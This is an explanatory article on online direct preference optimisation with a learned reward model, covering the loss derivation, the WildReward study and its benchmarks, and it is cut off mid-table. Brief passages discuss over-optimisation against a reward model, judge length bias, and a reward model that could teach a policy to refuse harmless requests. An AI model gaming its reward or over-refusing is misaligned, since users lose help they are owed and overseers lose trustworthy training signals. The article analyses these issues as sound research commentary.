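# Online direct preference optimisation with a learned reward model, in reasoning, instruction following and creative writing

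## What online DPO with a reward model is

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. In the original, offline form, the pairs are fixed before training starts. In the online form, the model being trained generates new responses during training, and a second model, the reward model, scores them to determine which is chosen. Developers apply the method to chat and reasoning models after pretraining on large amounts of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers.

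Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. The language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its weights. For a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the text before it. Long responses have very small probabilities, so the calculations use logarithms. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a second copy of the language model, usually the policy as it was at the start of training. It serves only as the point from which training measures how far the policy has moved.

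### From comparisons to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers usually start from the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a number instead of a next token, and train it on comparisons between responses. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains that people find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to give accurate absolute ratings.

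The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links such choices to scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change no prediction. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a 5 on another. Developers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over a set of human or AI comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Dong and colleagues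 concede that the formula may not capture the full complexity of human preference but defend it as a useful approximation.

### Deriving the loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method from which DPO descends, trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance between the two models is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses and is zero when the models agree. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty.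 It keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, derives line by line. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

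$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution over responses,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself: the reference model with every response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores half a point above another gains a factor of about 148 on it; at $\beta = 1$ the factor is about 1.6.

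Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two language models and no reward at all. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and asking it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss. It is shortest with a symbol for the log-ratio of a response, $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$:

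$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)]\big)\Big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over preference pairs. The log-ratio compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's, and it is positive if training has made the response more likely. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta$ times the log-ratio the implicit reward, because it takes the place of a reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into the probability that the chosen response wins, and $-\log$ converts that probability into a loss, which is small when the margin is large and positive. Computing the loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and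 one for each under the reference model.

### One pair, worked through

At the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the margin is zero. The loss is therefore $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 = 0.693$, whatever the two texts contain.

Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then assigns the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected one about 0.37 times. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554.

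The gradient, which determines how the weights change, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ weights the pair, and it has fallen from 0.5 at the start to about 0.426 now. If the policy had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.3, the weight would be 0.574 and the loss 0.854. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

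The weight falls slowly as the gap between the log-ratios grows. In the example, the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of about 20 in favour of the chosen one, but the weight has dropped by only 15%. The gap would have to reach about 22 for the weight to fall to 0.1. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same gap of 3 gives a margin of 0.03 and a weight of 0.4925, almost unchanged from the start. A small $\beta$ therefore ties the policy only loosely to the reference model, because a pair keeps nearly its starting weight even after the policy has moved far from the reference.

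The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4, which mean that both responses have become less likely, produce the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO, where the probability of the chosen response also falls and the freed probability goes to text that appears in neither response.

### Why the reward model came back

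Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without fitting a separate reward model or sampling from the language model during training. Online DPO with a reward model brings back both, so it seems to give up the advantages they claimed for DPO.

Adding a reward model to DPO undoes less of DPO's simplification than it might seem. In RLHF, the reward model judges new responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses those judgements to update the weights. DPO replaced the reinforcement-learning algorithm with a classification loss, but it still relied on judgements from people who had compared responses beforehand. A fixed set of comparisons is enough as long as its responses resemble what the policy writes, which they do less and less as the policy changes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish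 an initial mismatch, which arises because another model often wrote the dataset, from a gradual one that grows during training. Fresh pairs remove both, but they need fresh labels. In their experiments, a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 updates and 256,000 samples, more than any team of human annotators could label while the training run waited.

A harder objection is that it is unclear what a reward model can add to fixed comparisons if it learned from the same kind of data. In response, Dong and colleagues conjecture that a model that judges responses usually generalises better than one that writes them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews work consistent with this, in which separate reward models handle unfamiliar data better than DPO's implicit reward, which overfits the pairs it has seen.

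Guo and colleagues are less confident in the reward model. It also learned from responses that some other model wrote, and it must now judge text from a policy that changes during training. They compared online DPO using a reward model with online DPO in which a large general-purpose language model picked the better response. The reward-model version won fewer than 30% of comparisons, according to an automatic judge. It still beat reinforcement learning with the same reward model, so the DPO loss was not the cause of the poor result. The experiment shows that the outcome depends heavily on what supplies the labels, though one experiment with one reward model cannot show that reward models are inferior in general. A poor labeller also allows over-optimisation, in which the scores keep rising after the responses have stopped improving.

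Online DPO keeps part of offline DPO's memory advantage over proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. PPO needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network that predicts future reward. Online DPO needs the first three, and offline DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

### From iterative DPO to the open recipe of 2024

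Training on fresh responses is older than DPO. Dong and colleagues credit Anthropic's work on Claude in 2022 and Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 with showing that repeated rounds of sampling, feedback and training improve a model substantially, though both used PPO.

DPO appeared in May 2023, and by the end of that year several groups had combined it with new data. Tianqi Liu and colleagues used a reward model to filter samples so that the pairs resembled the output of the optimal policy. Jing Xu and colleagues introduced iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels responses from the latest policy, the policy trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Wei Xiong and colleagues explained theoretically why exploring with new samples helps. Early in 2024, the company Snorkel showed that the labeller could be small by publicly releasing a policy trained with a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters.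 The policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

Guo and colleagues shortened the cycle in February 2024 with online AI feedback, a method that draws two new responses for every prompt at every update and has a language model choose between them, without a reward model. Changing the instructions to that language model changes what the policy learns. Instructing it to favour short answers cut the policy's average response from about 120 tokens to about 40, but made the responses somewhat less helpful. Human raters preferred the online versions of DPO and two similar methods to the offline versions about 66% of the time.

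*RLHF Workflow*, from Salesforce and the University of Illinois later that year, returned to using a learned reward model as the labeller. Dong and colleagues trained reward and preference models on open comparison datasets and used model-generated labels for several rounds of DPO. They released the models, data and code so that groups without a budget for human labelling could reproduce the procedure. In their general scheme, each round trains on its new pairs together with those from earlier rounds.

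### The loop

Stripped of variations, online DPO with a reward model has five steps.

1. Sample. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score. The reward model gives every response a number.
3. Pair. The training program marks a high-scoring response as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected.
4. Update. The program computes the DPO loss on these pairs and changes the policy's weights by one step.
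5. Repeat. The updated policy writes the responses for the next batch.

The loss in step 4 is the one derived above. The only change is in where the pairs come from, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) makes explicit by placing the policy under the expectation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{online}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; (y_c, y_r) \sim \pi_{\theta^-}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)]\big)\Big].$$

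As before, $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio to the reference model. The minus sign on $\theta^-$ marks weights that the gradient ignores. Changing the weights also changes which responses the policy writes, and so which pairs it trains on, but Guo and colleagues leave this effect out of the gradient by treating the sampled text and its labels as fixed data at each update. The gradient step is therefore as simple as in offline DPO and takes as little compute. However, the loss is a poor measure of progress, because it is computed on different pairs in each batch. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, adds that no theoretical guarantee links a fall in the DPO loss to a given rise in expected reward.

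Online DPO can only rank responses that the policy produces. If every response to a hard prompt is wrong, the chosen one is wrong too, and training on the pair can at best teach the policy to prefer the less bad answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as the main limit of online DPO, which improves the policy's choice among responses it can already produce but does little to introduce ones it rarely writes.

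### Offline, semi-online and online

Step 5 assumes that the copy of the policy that writes responses always has the latest weights. Lanchantin and colleagues vary this with a setting, $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of that copy. In online DPO, $s = 1$, so the copy gets new weights before every batch. In offline DPO, $s = \infty$, so the copy never changes after the start. Anything in between is semi-online, and they tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. Iterative DPO also falls in between, with an interval that often covers a full pass through the prompts. A longer interval lets many machines write responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer, but those responses come from slightly older weights.

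Authors use "online" and "offline" differently, so comparing their claims requires checking what they mean by each. "Online" in *RLHF Workflow* means a few large rounds, which is semi-online by the definition above. "Offline" responses come from the starting policy itself in Lanchantin and colleagues' work, whereas Guo and colleagues meant datasets written by other models. Those datasets start further from the policy, so a win over this second baseline may come partly from the source of the responses as well as from their age.

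### The same scores in PPO and GRPO

PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can run on the same prompts with the same reward model, but they use the size of each score. PPO reduces the score by a penalty for departing from the reference model, then compares the result with the value network's prediction. It raises or lowers each token's probability according to the difference, called the advantage, and clips the change so that one batch cannot move the policy too far. GRPO has no value network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and, in the version Lanchantin and colleagues use, takes each response's score minus the group's average as its advantage. If four responses score 4, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 2 and the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1, so GRPO strongly raises the probability of the best response and more mildly lowers that of the two weakest. Online DPO with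 highest-against-lowest pairing would label the 4 as preferred and one of the 1s as rejected, and would discard the other two responses and the size of the gap between the scores.

The derivation assumes Bradley-Terry labels, which are random, so a response with a slightly higher score would still lose many of its comparisons. A program that always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen removes this randomness, and a lead of 0.1 then produces the same label as a lead of 5. The loss on such a pair keeps shrinking as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. The trained policy therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on $\beta$, and the exact optimum $\pi^*$ is only a guide to the result.

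He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, object to online AI preferences on these grounds, because a binary label leaves out finer information that the AI labeller could provide. They instead have the labeller assign rewards to the policy's responses, then use those rewards to weight supervised fine-tuning on the responses. They report better results than both online AI feedback and online RLHF. Their argument is strongest where the size of a score can be trusted. A reward model fitted to comparisons is trained only on which response won, not by how much, and using a binary label at least keeps errors in the size of its scores out of the update.

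## A complete training run and its results

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole procedure, from raw chat logs to a finished policy. The team, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, trained a reward model on what users wrote after receiving an answer, then used that model to label pairs for online DPO. They released the study in February 2026 and published it that July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The study is a good worked example because it compares the online run with the untrained policy, an offline run and an online run that used a different reward model.

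### From chat logs to labelled responses

WildChat is a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Its users did not rate the responses, so the only sign of what they thought is what they typed next. A user who writes "I asked for Python, not C++" is unhappy with the previous response, and one who writes "Thanks, this solves it" is satisfied.

Few follow-up messages clearly show what the user thought of the previous response, and most that do are complaints. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no view of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They also read 200 of the messages by hand and found that users often complained when ChatGPT had correctly refused a dangerous request, a systematic error that gave good responses bad labels. In *User Feedback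 in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi studied feedback in WildChat and a second set of logs. They call this feedback "noisy as a learning signal" in the paper's subtitle.

To build the training set, Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese conversations and removed requests that needed images, web search or outside documents. They also dropped very short messages and conversations with more than 20 earlier turns. gpt-oss-120b then sorted the follow-up messages into five levels (explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction), and two corrections followed.

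- Some neutral cases became positive. This happened when the user's request closely resembled another request, at most two turns away, whose response had received positive feedback. The change added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. The team checked the reasoning behind it on 20 examples, and 90% of them supported it.
- gpt-oss-120b reviewed complaints about refusals and found about 572 in which the refusal had been right.

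After dropping the remaining neutral cases, the team had about 186,000 responses, each with one of four levels.

Some of the "user feedback" labels probably reflect another language model's opinion. The labelling instructions told gpt-oss-120b to rely on strong evidence in the user's message. Where the message was unclear, they allowed it to assess the response itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Peng and colleagues do not report how many labels came from this fallback, but the totals suggest that the number could be large. If 12,310 examples were a 29% increase, there were about 42,000 positive labels before it and roughly 131,000 negative ones, a ratio of one to three. The earlier three-way classification found one positive message for every 17 negative ones, even though it already counted enthusiastic follow-up questions as positive.

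### Training the reward model

Bradley-Terry training needs two responses to the same prompt, and WildChat usually has one. Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, a method for labels that have an order but no fixed distance between them. They numbered the levels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). For an input $x$, made up of the conversation so far, the latest request and the response, the reward model outputs three probabilities: that the level $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss on one example is

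$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\log P(y>k \mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\,\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. This is three yes-or-no classification losses added together. The score is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k \mid x).$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. They imply a 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% chance of levels 1 to 4, and the score is the mean level under these chances, 2.8. If the true label is 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, and the loss is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.7 - \log 0.8$, or about 0.69.

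The team trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. They trained each for one pass through the data, with a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The downloadable version differs slightly from this description. The model card for *WildReward*, from the team's THU-KEG account, lists five levels, including neutral, and scores from 1 to 5. A threshold chosen on one scale will be wrong on the other, so anyone repeating the policy run needs to know which version they have.

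The reward model is trained on single responses, so its loss never compares two responses to the same prompt. The model can therefore reduce the loss partly by learning which kinds of request tend to end in complaints, whatever the response. Online DPO depends on how well the reward model ranks different responses to one prompt. Knowing which requests draw complaints doesn't improve that ranking, because it would shift the scores of all the responses together and leave their order unchanged.

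### How well it ranks responses

Peng and colleagues tested this on several public benchmarks of responses whose relative quality is already known. The most useful comparison is with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024 built on Llama 3, because the team later also trained a policy with it. On RewardBench, a widely used set of such comparisons, WildReward-8B picked the better response 86.0% of the time and ArmoRM 90.4%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where length and style make the worse response look attractive, WildReward-8B scored 69.7% and ArmoRM 55.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. WildReward-8B also scored higher than ArmoRM on the study's five other measures.

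The team suggests that WildReward does well on RM-Bench Hard because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. This is plausible, but the base model could also explain the result. Qwen3 is newer than Llama 3, and a base model that knows more facts would be harder to fool with style. Separating the two explanations would require training the same Qwen3 model on ordinary preference pairs, which the team did not do. Three members of the team also helped to create RM-Bench, so confirmation from another group would be useful.

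In a separate experiment, the team built two series of training sets of matching sizes, one with feedback from ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on feedback from more users ranked responses better at every dataset size tested.

The refusal corrections affected only about 0.3% of the data but had a large effect. They raised the share of sensitive prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should beat the refusal. Peng and colleagues present the correction as an improvement, and the average of the two figures does rise, from about 63% to 81%. But a policy trained with a reward model that prefers a refusal on 28% of harmless prompts could learn to refuse too often, and none of the benchmarks used for the policy tests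 for that.

#### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The team used the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair as a measure of confidence. They fitted a curve that converts gaps into probabilities on half of the medium-difficulty RM-Bench pairs, then tested it on the other half. Confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points for WildReward and 8.81 for ArmoRM.

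The size of the gap helps predict whether WildReward ranks a pair correctly. About half of the pairs had a gap above 0.2, and WildReward ranked 87% of these correctly. Its accuracy on all the pairs was about 78%, which implies only about 70% on the rest. A developer could discard the pairs with narrow gaps or send them to a stronger labeller. Peng and colleagues suggest the second option for future work, but they don't describe using the gap to filter pairs in their policy training.

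They also tested whether scores are comparable between prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores need not be. On 948 WildChat responses held out of training, WildReward separated responses users liked from those they disliked much better than the conventional reward models did. The test favours WildReward because the test labels came from the same pipeline as its training data. A model could also score higher by learning which requests attract complaints. Online DPO compares responses only within a prompt, so comparability between prompts played no part in the policy run.

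### Training the policy

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Meta had already trained extensively with DPO, so any gain came on top of earlier preference training. The 20,000 prompts came from Infinity-Instruct, an open collection of instructions. The model gpt-oss-120b rated their difficulty from 1 to 5, and the team discarded those rated 1 or 5. About 60% of the final set were subjective tasks, 20% were maths and 20% were commonsense reasoning.

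Training then followed the loop described in the previous section. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest-scoring one. The batch size was 64 and the learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the batch size counts prompts, each update used 512 new responses to make 64 pairs, and one pass through the prompts took about 313 updates and 160,000 responses.

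Peng and colleagues do not report $\beta$ or the number of passes through the prompts, both of which are needed to repeat the run. They also do not say whether they used the 4- or 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward for scoring.

Two further runs served as comparisons. The first used online DPO with ArmoRM in place of WildReward. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so the reward models' different scales cannot affect the result. The second used offline DPO with WildReward. Before training, the starting policy generated four responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a fixed pair.

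### What the benchmarks ask for

Four of the six benchmarks have answers that a program can check.

- GSM8K consists of primary-school maths word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Only the final number counts.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder problems from school mathematics competitions, in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory.
- MMLU-Pro asks multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
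- IFEval gives instructions that a program can verify, such as writing more than a certain number of words or avoiding a particular letter or word. It tests whether the response obeys them and ignores whether it is any good.

IFEval accuracy can be measured in four ways. It can be the share of individual instructions obeyed or the share of prompts with every instruction obeyed, and either can be scored strictly or with allowance for small formatting differences. Peng and colleagues report the average of all four, so their figures are not directly comparable with the strict prompt-level accuracy that some other studies use.

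The other two benchmarks cover open-ended requests and need a judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public chatbot demonstration. A judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate.

Judges tend to favour longer responses, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit this. Simply telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its win rate against its own ordinary responses from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

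$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{len}} / s_{\text{len}}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is GPT-4 Turbo. $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in length between their responses, and $s_{\text{len}}$ is the standard deviation of that difference. $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult instruction $x$ is, and the regression estimates the other parameters from the judge's verdicts. The function $\tanh$ flattens out, so each extra word matters less once the difference is large. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. With this correction, the same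 change of instructions moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the ranking of models and human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Arena-Hard uses difficult, often technical requests that users sent to Chatbot Arena. A judge again compares the tested model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. Peng and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge for both benchmarks. They report the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval 2.0 but mention no length correction for Arena-Hard.

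### The results

All figures are percentages.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 83.6 | 49.6 | 78.7 | 48.0 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| WildReward, offline DPO | 84.3 | 48.6 | 80.9 | 48.5 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| ArmoRM, online DPO | 86.7 | 49.4 | 80.6 | 50.3 | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| WildReward, online DPO | 87.9 | 51.6 | 82.1 | 48.9 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

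Online DPO with WildReward improved on the starting policy on every benchmark. The largest gains were 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 7.8 on Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks scored by a judge model. IFEval rose by 3.4 points and GSM8K by 4.3, which removed about a quarter of the starting policy's errors on GSM8K.

The two-point gain on MATH-500 is much weaker evidence, since it amounts to ten problems out of 500. If the trained and untrained policies got different results on 100 problems, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 is easier to trust. With 805 instructions and win rates around 40%, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly 2.4 points, so this gain is well outside the noise, but the 3.4-point lead over the ArmoRM policy on the same benchmark could be due to chance.

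These estimates cover only the variation that comes from which questions a benchmark contains. Training also involves randomness, because a different seed changes the order of the prompts and the responses that the policy samples. Peng and colleagues report no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

The maths gains came from training with a reward model that had learned from chat, without a verifier. However, one in five training prompts was a maths problem, which may have helped, because training on chat prompts alone has reduced maths performance in other work.

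#### WildReward against ArmoRM

The two online runs provide the study's cleanest comparison because, as far as the study reports, they differ only in the reward model. The policy trained with WildReward scored higher than the one trained with ArmoRM on five of the six benchmarks, most clearly on Arena-Hard, but 1.4 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

A developer choosing between the two by RewardBench score would have picked ArmoRM, which led by four points but produced the weaker policy. Both sizes of WildReward scored higher than ArmoRM on RM-Bench Hard. This does not establish that RM-Bench Hard is the better guide in general, because two reward models are too few to show a pattern and the five other measures also favoured WildReward-8B.

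ArmoRM was also a fairly weak baseline by 2026. Peng and colleagues tested eight conventional reward models, and ArmoRM scored lowest on three of the seven measures. The strongest, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, beat WildReward-8B on five of the seven, but the team did not train a policy with it. The study therefore supports the claim that labels from chat logs can train a useful reward model, but leaves open whether they do better than the best preference pairs available.

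#### Online against offline

Offline DPO raised the average by only half a point, and most of that came from IFEval. Peng and colleagues suggest the cause was the gradual mismatch that Guo and colleagues described. They recommend that future studies test reward models with online DPO.

However, the online run also chose its pairs from eight responses, while the offline run chose from four. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of eight is about 2.8 standard deviations, against 2.1 for four. The online run therefore had more clearly separated pairs as well as fresher ones, and the table does not separate the two effects. An offline run with eight responses per prompt would have done so with little extra work. The study also does not report whether the two runs had the same number of updates, or whether the team tuned the learning rate and $\beta$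 for each.

#### Chat scores and the claim about creative writing

The study's summary lists creative writing among the skills that improved, based on results from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. These are general chat benchmarks that mix requests for stories and poems with requests for facts, advice and code, and the study gives no separate result for writing. A higher win rate shows that a judge preferred the policy's answers overall, but it is weak evidence of better plot, style or originality, for which there are dedicated tests.

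Peng and colleagues also take the same two scores as a sign that WildReward has captured authentic human preferences. No person compared the policies' responses, so that claim depends on gpt-4o-mini's choices matching people's. Dubois and colleagues found high agreement with human votes for a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, but that result may not hold for a smaller model. Because the judge is different, 41.3% is also not comparable with published AlpacaEval 2.0 results from the standard judge. Comparisons between rows of the table are sounder because the same judge evaluated every policy.

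The training and the evaluation may share biases. WildReward learned from ChatGPT responses labelled by an OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model judged the results. A policy that imitated the style of OpenAI's models could therefore win more comparisons without being more useful to people. This concern does not apply to the gains on GSM8K and IFEval, because a program can check those answers.

Longer responses could also explain part of the gain on Arena-Hard, but the study does not report the policies' response lengths. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, since the gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 was just as large after correcting for length.

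All of these results come from one policy. A larger or newer one might gain less, because an 8-billion-parameter reward model would be less accurate at distinguishing that policy's good responses from its better ones. Peng and colleagues expect more prompts to bring further gains, but the table covers only the end of each run, so it doesn't show whether the policy was still improving when training stopped.

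## Choosing and testing the reward model

Replacing ArmoRM with WildReward raised the average score of Peng and colleagues' policy by about two points, but they had to finish both runs to learn which reward model was better. Comparing reward models this way takes a lot of compute. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, while testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark took about eight minutes. The benchmark is useful only if it predicts the results of training, and the evidence on that is mixed.

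### How each kind ranks responses

The standard reward model is the scalar kind described earlier, which ranks responses by their scores. Lanchantin and colleagues used one such model, Athene-RM from the American company Nexusflow, for chat prompts. Another example is Skywork-Reward, a family of open models from the Chinese company Skywork. The Skywork team trained its early models on about 80,000 preference pairs selected from existing datasets. A second-generation Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored highest in Malik and colleagues' comparison, ahead of models about nine times its size.

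ArmoRM is a multi-objective model that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network sets the weight of each rating according to the prompt. The weighted sum is a single score, so the training program can use it like the score from a scalar model. The separate ratings help a developer find out why a response scored well.

A pairwise model reads two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. The small labeller that Snorkel used in 2024 worked this way. Comparing the responses directly can reveal a difference that two separate scores would miss, but the result may change when their order is swapped. The results can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no response is clearly the best.

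Generative reward models write their verdict as text. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the model reads the prompt and two responses and writes an analysis, from which a simple program extracts the name of the winner. A developer can also ask the model to rate each response from 1 to 10, but Malik and colleagues found that language models tend to give the same rating to several responses in a group of four. Online DPO needs a further rule to form a pair from two responses with equal ratings.

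Generative models are most attractive where judging a response takes reasoning. In Malik and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, chose the correct maths answer out of four 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the leading Skywork model. Over all six subjects together, the Skywork model scored higher, with 84.1% to Gemini's 79.5%.

### What scoring costs

The compute required depends on how many times the reward model must run for each prompt and on whether it generates text. The table assumes eight responses per prompt, as in Peng and colleagues' run.

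| Kind | Output | Work for eight responses |
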